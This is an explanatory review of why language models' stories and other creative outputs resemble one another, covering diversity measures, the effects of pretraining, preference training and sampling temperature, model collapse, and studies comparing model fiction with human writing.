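# Homogenisation in the creative output of language models trained on existing text

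## What homogenisation means and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of existing writing and code. People use these models to write stories, poems, messages, dialogue and software. The individual results are often good. A request for a short story usually produces one with a named character, an atmospheric setting and a complete plot. When the same request is sent a thousand times, the stories are still competent, but they share many of their names, settings and plots. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found a lighthouse in about half of the 20,000 stories it collected. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied stories from 20 models in four languages and measured how often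 two characters drawn at random from one model's output share a first name. Under ordinary prompting the average was 7.3%, the rate expected if there were only about fourteen names, all equally common.

Homogenisation means that the outputs in a set resemble one another more than those in a stated comparison set do, such as human answers to the same prompt (the request that the user types). It is therefore a property of one set relative to another, not of a single story. Researchers often use the term *mode collapse*, meaning that a model concentrates on a few of the outputs it could produce. *Model collapse* is a different effect, the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on text that models wrote.

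### How a model is made and used

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model receives stretches of existing text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The result is a base model, which only continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions in the same style.

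Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict text, using example prompts with suitable answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This is usually done with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

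The stages use very different amounts of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. For the version that reasons before answering, SFT then used about 2.3 million examples, DPO about 200,000 pairs, and RL about 105,000 prompts.

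At each position, a trained model produces a list of probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure draws one token from the list, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two settings control the draw. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the next token is a character's name and the candidates are Elias at 0.6, Mara at 0.3 and Tom at 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperatures near zero, the draw almost always produces Elias. The other setting, top-p, keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.9 and the original probabilities, it keeps Elias and Mara and discards Tom.

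Part of any measured sameness may therefore come from the sampling settings, which differ between studies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of replies to open-ended requests, used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every version of Olmo 3, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. They did so to hold the settings constant, which is the right choice for comparing versions, but the difference in settings between the two studies makes their absolute figures hard to compare.

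### Formulaic, derivative and homogeneous

People who complain about machine writing tend to conflate three things. One is formulaic text, which follows a template. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list familiar examples, including the construction "It's not X, it's Y", the stock phrase "a shimmer of light" and intensifiers such as "profoundly". A reader with some knowledge of the genre can recognise a template in a single text.

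Researchers test whether text is derivative, meaning that it reuses existing text, by checking what share of its word sequences also occurs in a large reference collection. The findings conflict. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) cites one group that found professional authors scored 66.2% higher than models on a measure of this type, and another that found post-training raised models' scores above the average human's. It also cites two evaluations in which researchers caution against using the novelty of word sequences to measure creativity, because it does not match expert judgment.

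Outputs are homogeneous when they resemble each other, formulaic when they follow a template, and derivative when they draw closely on earlier texts. Outputs can have one of these properties without the others. A thousand sonnets on different subjects are formulaic, and a thousand passages copied from different novels are derivative, but both sets are varied. A model that invented a new plot and then returned it every time would be highly homogenised without copying anything. Evidence that a model copies its training text is therefore not evidence of homogenisation.

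Homogenisation has two forms that need to be measured separately: within-model repetition, which is similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt, and cross-model similarity, which is similarity among different models' answers to that prompt. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 prompts, then averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers from one model and, separately, over pairs from two different models. A user can get variety by switching models if each model repeats only itself, but switching helps little if all the models draw on the same small stock of ideas.

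In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) borrow a finer division from ecology, where researchers measure species diversity within a site, between sites, and across the whole region. The equivalents for language models are the diversity within each model's answers, the diversity among the models' average positions, and the diversity of all answers pooled. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, there is no diversity within either model's answers, but there is some in the pooled answers.

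Variety can be measured across several answers to one prompt or across single answers to many prompts. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, make this distinction and measure only the second kind. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by giving each prompt its own apt answer but repeating that answer word for word whenever it gets the same prompt.

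### The main measures

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. Together, the sentences "the keeper lit the lamp" and "the keeper saw the ship" contain eight two-word runs, of which seven are different, so the score is 7/8, or 0.875. For single words, it is 6/10. The score measures lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases. It takes little computation and is easy to inspect.

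The Distinct metric is also known to be biased by sentence length. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, computed it for sets of 2,000 sentences at a range of lengths, using film subtitles and artificial sentences drawn from one fixed distribution of words. The score fell sharply as the sentences grew longer, even for the artificial sentences, whose underlying variety was the same by construction. A model that merely writes shorter answers can therefore look more diverse. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues draw the same number of n-grams, 40,000, from every set, while Karouzos and colleagues divide by the number of different n-grams expected by chance in a text of that size.

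File compression can also measure homogenisation, because repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, found that fast compression programs capture much the same information as slow comparisons of overlapping n-grams. They recommend reporting the compression ratio together with two measures of overlap, because the three are only weakly related.

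Word counts capture little of a text's meaning, so researchers measure semantic diversity by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Averaging the distance over every pair in a set gives the mean pairwise distance. Jiang and colleagues report the mean similarity instead, Karouzos and colleagues report the mean distance, and Guo and colleagues report half the mean distance.

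Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative that reads as a count. For n texts, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ. These are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If the set consists of groups of identical texts, and texts in different groups have nothing in common, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the set. The score is 1 if all the texts are the same and n if all are unrelated. Between these extremes, it estimates the effective number of distinct texts in the set.

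Four stories are enough to see how the two measures behave. Let identical stories have similarity 1 and unrelated stories similarity 0.

| The four stories | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated across pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

Four stories make six pairs. If the set contains two pairs of identical stories, two of the six distances are 0 and four are 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or about 0.67. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, their entropy is ln 2, and the Vendi score is 2. If three stories are identical and one is different, three distances are 0 and three are 1, so the mean is 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, their entropy is about 0.562, and the Vendi score is about 1.75. Both sets contain two distinct stories, but both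 measures are lower for the second set because three of its four stories are the same.

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score diverge as variety grows. In a large set divided evenly into two, four or eight unrelated groups of identical items, the mean distance is close to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. Friedman and Dieng criticise average distance because it levels off as a set becomes more varied.

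With real embeddings, the similarity between two answers to one prompt is seldom near 0, even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a language and usually a length. Schaeffer and colleagues put the typical similarity between different ideas under one prompt at about 0.7. Four stories with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair have a mean distance of 0.3 and a Vendi score of about 2.2, though a reader would count four ideas. A Vendi score computed from embeddings is therefore best used to compare sets, not as a literal count of ideas.

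*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures of diversity. It divides diversity into variety (how many kinds of item there are), balance (how evenly the items spread over the kinds) and disparity (how far apart the kinds lie). Splitting four items two and two between two kinds, rather than three and one, changes only the balance. The paper checked whether each measure correctly ranked collections of 10,000 items in which one component rose in five known steps. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21, did well on artificial data and roughly half as well on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi score did better on both, and graph entropy did best overall.

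No measure responded to only one component, and some results changed with the embedding model. For example, mean pairwise distance captured balance badly with one model and well with another. The test used single sentences, so its ranking may not apply to whole stories. The results still give a reason to trust a finding more when it holds across several measures and more than one embedding model.

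### Differences that people notice

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, compared automatic measures with human readers. They separate diversity of form (how something is said) from diversity of content (what is said). Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a given opening, making them as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. Both sets of responses vary in form, but only the first varies in content. In answer to a question about what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes, the first set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while the second consists of five ways of saying that it was not much.

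Tevet and Berant then looked for the cut-off score on each measure that best separated the two types of set. The best cut-off for distinct n-grams correctly sorted 77% of the sets of story endings, 67% of the dialogue replies and 68% of the sentence completions, compared with 50% for guessing. An embedding measure reached 90%, 79% and 81%, and ratings by human readers reached 95%, 81% and 89%. Human ratings were clearly better than the embedding measure for stories but only slightly better for dialogue, and the size of the gap is probably out of date because embedding models have changed since 2020. Word counts fail for a more basic reason, which is that a paraphrase deliberately changes the words while keeping the meaning.

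Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3 with the finished reasoning version on story prompts. The lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only lexical diversity would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

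Human ratings also have limits. In pilot work, Tevet and Berant found that people give low diversity ratings to varied sets of low-quality texts and struggle to judge more than ten texts at once. Thennal and Hatzel avoid the second problem by asking annotators which of two candidate stories is closer in narrative to a reference story. If model stories resemble each other more than human stories do, annotators given a model's story as the reference should tend to choose another model's story over a human one. Two annotators judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86% of them. Agreement fell to between 73% and 76% when the candidates came from two different models, neither of which had written the reference. The best automatic substitute agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, which makes it usable for comparing more stories than a panel of readers could. The method ranks similarity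 within a given pool of writers, so its percentages depend on which writers are included.

### What a fair comparison needs

Homogenisation is measured by comparing texts, so a poor comparison set can create a false impression of it or hide it. The texts compared should answer the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers as a reference for the scale, and the dispute over their study is largely about how little such a reference can prove. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, which answers to the same prompt will exceed just by staying on the subject.

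The texts being compared also have to match in length and quality. Length distorts word counts, as Liu and colleagues showed, and poor quality can be mistaken for variety. In Tevet and Berant's temperature experiment, a small model wrote endings for a story about a fire next door. At a low temperature, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At a high temperature the endings differed, but partly because one of them, which said that it turned out to be a mechanic, made no sense. Karouzos and colleagues address this problem by computing diversity both over all outputs and over only the correct ones, so that making fewer mistakes does not count as a loss of ideas. Their method works for tasks with checkable answers, but not for stories.

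Thennal and Hatzel matched human and model stories by prompt. They took human stories from a Reddit forum where users answer each other's writing prompts, and kept those of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have influenced the other. This filtering left only 44 prompts, each of which they gave to every model twice. The upvote threshold ensures some quality, but it may also favour what that forum's readers like and so make the human set narrower than human writing in general.

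Researchers also need a human comparison set to tell whether a model's repeated answer is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that keeps returning it might be faithfully reproducing human habits. Such sets are becoming hard to collect. When the same researchers ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left the results out.

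The result also depends on which human texts the model's output is compared with. Fifty answers from one model can be compared with one answer from each of fifty people, or with fifty answers from one person. Fifty people have different upbringings and reading histories to draw on, while a single author asked for the same story fifty times would surely begin to repeat. Most comparisons use a group of people. That is the right choice if the worry is that many people will come to rely on one model instead of their own imaginations. It is a harsh test of whether a model is less inventive than a person, and a result for one question does not answer the other. The number of texts matters too, because a Vendi score can never exceed it, so scores from 16 answers and from 50 are on different scales.

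More diversity is not always better. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight categories by what would make two answers usefully different. A question with one correct answer calls for no diversity. A mathematics problem calls for different methods that reach the same result, a request for advice for different points of view, and a story for differences in features such as plot, genre and setting. The researchers call answers functionally diverse if a user would find them meaningfully different for the task. General measures of diversity do not account for these differences between tasks, and neither do general remedies for homogenisation. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for different answers, models gave an average of about two different answers in five attempts at questions with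 only one correct answer.

To test the scheme, 22 people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half of the people used the categories as a guide and half did not. Language models that judged the pairs using the categories correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgement of the unguided group, compared with 0.78 for an embedding measure and 0.63 for a vocabulary measure. Much of the models' lead comes from the factual categories, where the decision is easy. On creative writing, which had only 15 pairs, the three models scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, and the embedding measure scored 0.79. The human annotators also agreed with each other less often on creative writing than on any other category.

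## Why learning from existing text might produce typical output

### The argument from unmade choices

A popular explanation for homogenisation is that a model trained on existing text can only return an average of it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version in a New Yorker essay of August 2024. He estimates that writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while writing a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred (quoted in Willison, 2024). The program has to fill in the rest. Chiang says one way it can do this is to average the choices other writers made, which produces bland text.

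The argument is strongest as a claim about information. A hundred words cannot specify a ten-thousand-word story, so about 99% of the choices must come from somewhere other than the user. If thousands of people send similar prompts to the same program, most of each story comes from the program they share. A longer prompt would reduce the program's share, but a better model would not. In another passage, quoted in the link post *A.I. and Art*, Chiang imagines a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a novel of the same length, but doubts that companies want to build one, because they sell these programs on producing far more than the user puts in.

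Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI was not writing good poetry, but rejects the idea that the technology itself rules out good art and thinks the cause is still somewhat mysterious.

The model almost certainly makes most of the creative choices, but so does a human author working from a hundred-word brief, and different authors would choose differently. Homogenisation depends on whether the model fills the gaps in its instructions with average choices, which in turn depends on what training does.

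### What next-token training rewards

"Average" needs a definition, because there is no midpoint between a ghost story and a courtroom drama. It could mean the option that writers choose most often, in which case every output would be the same. It could also mean a random draw that picks each option as often as writers do, in which case the outputs would vary as much as the writers' choices.

Pretraining aims at the draw. Let p(y) be the share of text y among all the texts that could follow a given prompt, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q(y) over texts drawn from p. Adding and subtracting ln p(y) splits it into two parts:

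−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

Training cannot change the first part of the cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit. It is zero if the model gives every text its true probability, and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution, making rare choices exactly as often as writers do. This also holds when the model is trained one token at a time, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

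Suppose that half of all writers who get a certain prompt use plot A, 30% use plot B and 20% use plot C. A model that gives the plots these same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 1.03 nats, which equals the entropy of the writers' choices and is the lowest possible. A model that gives A 98% and the others 1% each has a cross-entropy of 2.31. A model that gives C no probability has an infinite cross-entropy, because it treats one text in five as impossible. Training a model only to predict text therefore does not imply averaging, and it heavily penalises a model that keeps returning the most common plot.

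Part of Chiang's complaint still applies to a perfect learner. It would assemble its stories from the kinds of choice that writers have already made in similar places, and the user would not have made those choices. But a thousand of its stories would be as varied as one story from each of a thousand writers, so homogenisation needs some further cause.

### Rare patterns, bare prompts and sampling

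Real models are not perfect learners. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error, each of which applies to a single round of training as well as to the repeated rounds it studies. One is that the training text is finite. A plot that occurs on average once in a million texts has a 37% chance of being missing from a collection of a million. Another is that the learning procedure may not find the best available fit.

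The remaining source of error is a model too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks. This is the one case where the model literally averages, since the best-fitting curve is centred between the peaks, where there may be no data. It is also wider than either peak. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows in small simulations that the problem comes from the restricted shape of the curve. A flexible model can fit both peaks, and the paper counts large language models as flexible.

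Cross-entropy penalises mild narrowing only slightly. A model that gives the three plots 66%, 24% and 10% has a cross-entropy of 1.09, barely above the minimum of 1.03. An imperfect learner could easily end up with probabilities like these, but it could just as easily end up with probabilities that are too even. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found errors in both directions. Supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy, had no built-in tendency towards repetition, and some combinations of model and dataset gave outputs more varied than the target texts. Imperfect learning can plausibly explain the loss of very rare material, but it is a poor explanation for models that return the same few common ideas.

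A second possible cause is the prompt. A model learns to predict text from its context, and existing text supplies a lot of context. A magazine story, for example, comes with an author's name, a house style and neighbouring stories. The bare instruction "write a short story" has none of this, and probably occurs mostly in writing exercises, forum posts and records of people using chatbots. A model that had learned perfectly would continue with the kind of story that follows such instructions, which is a small and conventional part of fiction. Assistants also put every request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and this narrows the context further. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding by Yun and colleagues that chat templates reduce diversity. The model's stories would look homogenised compared with all published fiction,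 but might not compared with what people write in response to the same bare instruction.

Sampling settings can narrow the output of even a perfect model. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that procedures that look for the most probable continuation over-represent the common parts of the distribution, no matter how accurately the model has learned it. The effect is large because a story contains so many choices. If a story has Chiang's 9,900 open choices and writers make the conventional one 90% of the time, drawing from those probabilities gives about 990 unconventional choices per story. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an unconventional choice falls from 10% to 1.2%, which leaves about 120. Always taking the most likely option leaves none. This last procedure best fits the word "average", and the operator selects it after training.

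### How preference training sharpens the distribution

Training on preferences has a different aim from prediction. A reward r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x, and training looks for the model π that scores highest on average. With no other constraint this goes badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from:

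average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the results rescaled to add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, we can write the rescaling constant as Z and replace r with β · ln exp(r/β). The objective then becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · ln Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

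Nothing in the formula favours typical answers. It takes the reference distribution and moves probability towards whatever earns a high reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that typicality enters through the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. If raters behave in this way, the reward contains a term for familiarity as well as one for quality. The probability that a base model gives to a text is a convenient measure of how familiar the text is, so the paper writes the reward as

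r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives a factor of exp((α/β) · ln π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

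The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so rescaling the probabilities removes it. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which raises large probabilities at the expense of small ones. When one answer is correct and the rest are wrong, the differences in r_true can outweigh this effect. When many answers are equally good, as with stories and jokes, r_true is flat across them and only the power changes their relative probabilities.

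Temperature has the same effect on a list of probabilities, since a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the effect of both on the three plots, treating each plot as a single text. The effective number of plots is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score.

| | Plot A | Plot B | Plot C | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
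| Reference distribution | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Typicality bias with α/β = 2, a power of 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.9 |

The effects of preference training and low-temperature sampling multiply. If preference training has applied a power of 3 and the operator samples at a temperature of 0.5, which applies a power of 2, the total power is 6. The plots then have probabilities of about 95%, 4% and 0.4%, and the effective number of plots is 1.2.

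The power acts on complete texts, not on plots, so the most popular plot does not necessarily end up the most probable. Suppose that plot A's 50% is spread evenly over ten different tellings, while plot B's 30% belongs to one stock version. The stock version is then the most likely single text, and a power of 3 gives it more than 95% of the two plots' combined probability. Sharpening therefore favours material that comes in a fixed form, which may be why it suits jokes so well.

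### The evidence for typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* tests the assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then estimated α, which measures how strongly the difference in probability predicted which answer the raters found more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving the difference from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised the more typical answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

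They also gave five base models 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets. The models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This second test is weaker evidence. It does not hold quality constant, so the preferred answers may be more probable because they are better written, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

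The HelpSteer result is more convincing, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably more helpful and also more likely under a base model, so part of the estimated α would reflect real helpfulness rather than bias. The answers are also mostly replies to requests for help, so they are indirect evidence about how people judge fiction.

It is also hard to tell from these figures how much sharpening to expect, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates use the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. With β at 0.1, the power is then only 1.03, which is too small to notice, but with β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it is nearly 4. The data support the existence of a preference for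 typical text, but whether it matters much in a given model depends on the training settings and the length of the answers. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's description of the preference as a fundamental cause.

### Rewards that leave one answer

The objective can produce a narrow model even if the raters have no bias towards the familiar. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two answers under the optimum, so that the rescaling constant cancels:

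ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, a difference in their rewards becomes an exponential difference in their probabilities after training. When β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the reference model gave it any, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a model will practically never produce an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, so the penalty doesn't help somebody who wants a second story.

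If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Correct answers usually get equal rewards when an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With equal rewards, the three plots would stay at 50%, 30% and 20% for any value of β. This doesn't narrow the output, but an answer that began a thousand times less likely than another remains so.

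Between these cases, β determines which plot is most likely. Suppose plot C, the rarest, earns a reward 0.1 higher than A and B. At a β of about 0.11, C and A are equally likely. At 0.01, C has more than 99.9% of the probability, so nearly all outputs share the plot that writers use least. Typicality bias always further favours outputs that were already likely under the reference model, whereas a small quirk in the reward can make a rare output the most likely. Both make outputs more similar, so researchers cannot distinguish them by measuring similarity alone.

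GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. When the researchers changed the reward so that the optimum gave all good answers equal probability, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often, so the model was capable of variety that the usual training did not encourage.

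The equal-rewards formula predicts that the two numbers should keep their original ratio, so it does not fully account for one of them disappearing, and it cannot explain runs that settled on the less likely number. Chance is a plausible reason. When both answers earn the same reward, any mixture of them does equally well, so training does little to correct a lucky run of 1s early on. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but developers have to tune. Some developers leave the penalty out. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 did not use one.

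The evidence is less clear for open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered semantic diversity from 0.220 to about 0.193 but raised lexical diversity, as also happened in the Olmo 3 stories. The number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed. With two versions of the modified reward, that number rose from 4.0 to 4.1 and 4.6, but semantic diversity stayed at 0.186 and 0.193. The correction worked well for two numbers but only partly for creative requests, where good answers are harder to identify and the reward is an estimate.

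### Training on text that models wrote

The remaining route is through the training data. Training with cross-entropy pushes a model to match its training text, so if other models wrote that text, the new model learns whatever narrowness they had. This can happen in one step. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's reasoning version used answers from just two other models. A model that learned perfectly from those answers would be as narrow as the models that wrote them.

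Model collapse can occur when this sampling is repeated, with each model trained on the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues show that it can happen even if every model learns its data perfectly, because each new dataset is a finite sample. A rare item may be missing from one sample by chance, and later models then cannot recover it. In the example with three plots, only one eventually remains, which is A with a probability of 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%. Repeated sampling therefore destroys variety even without any special preference for the most common plot.

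In their experiment with language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more of the sequences that were likely under the first model, and some that it would never have produced. Keeping a random 10% of the original data limited the damage to a minor loss of performance. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so the experiment combines the effects of repeated training and sampling.

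Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that the original data remains when models add text to the web. They trained successive generations of small models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. The error on held-out text rose with every round when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. For a simplified linear model, they proved that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other works that reached the same conclusion.

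Keeping the original data thus prevents collapse in the sense of ever-growing error, but it does not necessarily preserve variety. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. In the language test, the original data consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore supports keeping an unchanging source in the mixture, but it did not test human text, which it is reasonable to expect would serve at least as well.

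### What each explanation predicts about base models

Studying base models can help separate these explanations. If prediction itself produced averages, a base model's output would already be much less varied than people's answers to the same prompt, even when sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. If imperfect learning were the cause, the loss of variety would mainly affect rare material, and it should shrink as developers use larger models and more text.

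If sampling settings cause the repetition, a base model and an assistant should both become repetitive at a low temperature, and much of the problem should disappear at a temperature of 1. If the prompt causes it, the same base model should be varied in one context and repetitive in another. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, report that prompting alone can make base models converge as assistants do, and they argue that later training reveals favourites the model had already learned in pretraining. This complicates comparisons between base models and assistants, because a base model usually needs examples or a made-up setting before it will answer a request, and the researcher's choice of setting may decide the result.

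If preference training causes the narrowing, the base model should be varied and the finished assistant narrow. If typicality bias is the reason, the assistant's most common outputs should be those the base model already produced most often, whereas quirks in the reward could also favour outputs that were rare before. Text written by other models could have its effect at either stage. If it entered only in post-training, the base model should be unaffected. If it entered through the web, recent base models should be narrower than those trained on text collected before chatbots were common, even with identical prompts and sampling settings.

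## Stories and poems compared with human writing

### Plots that recur

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and sampled 100 continuations at a temperature of 1. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Each continuation is reasonable when read on its own.

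Xu and colleagues designed a score for this kind of repetition and called it Sui Generis, Latin for "of its own kind". They cut a story into short segments. After each cut, the model receives the story up to that point and writes a number of new continuations. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains the same plot event as a given later segment, ignoring names and other details. Let p_ij be the share of continuations written after segment j that contain the event in segment i. The score of segment i is

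SG_i = −Σ λ^j ln p_ij / Σ λ^j, with j running from 1 to i − 1

The constant λ is below 1, so continuations written from a shorter opening count for more. With λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the third segment of a story scores 1.23 if its event appears in 50% of the continuations written after the first segment and 10% of those written after the second. If the percentages are swapped, it scores 1.77, because the event appears often only when the model is given more of the story.

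The researchers scored 100 stories, about 3,700 segments, from a Reddit writing forum and from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. The stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, leading models at the time but long since overtaken, often combined plot events that also appeared in other continuations by both models. Events from the human stories rarely recurred. The ranking of segments by score also agreed moderately well with how surprising human readers found them.

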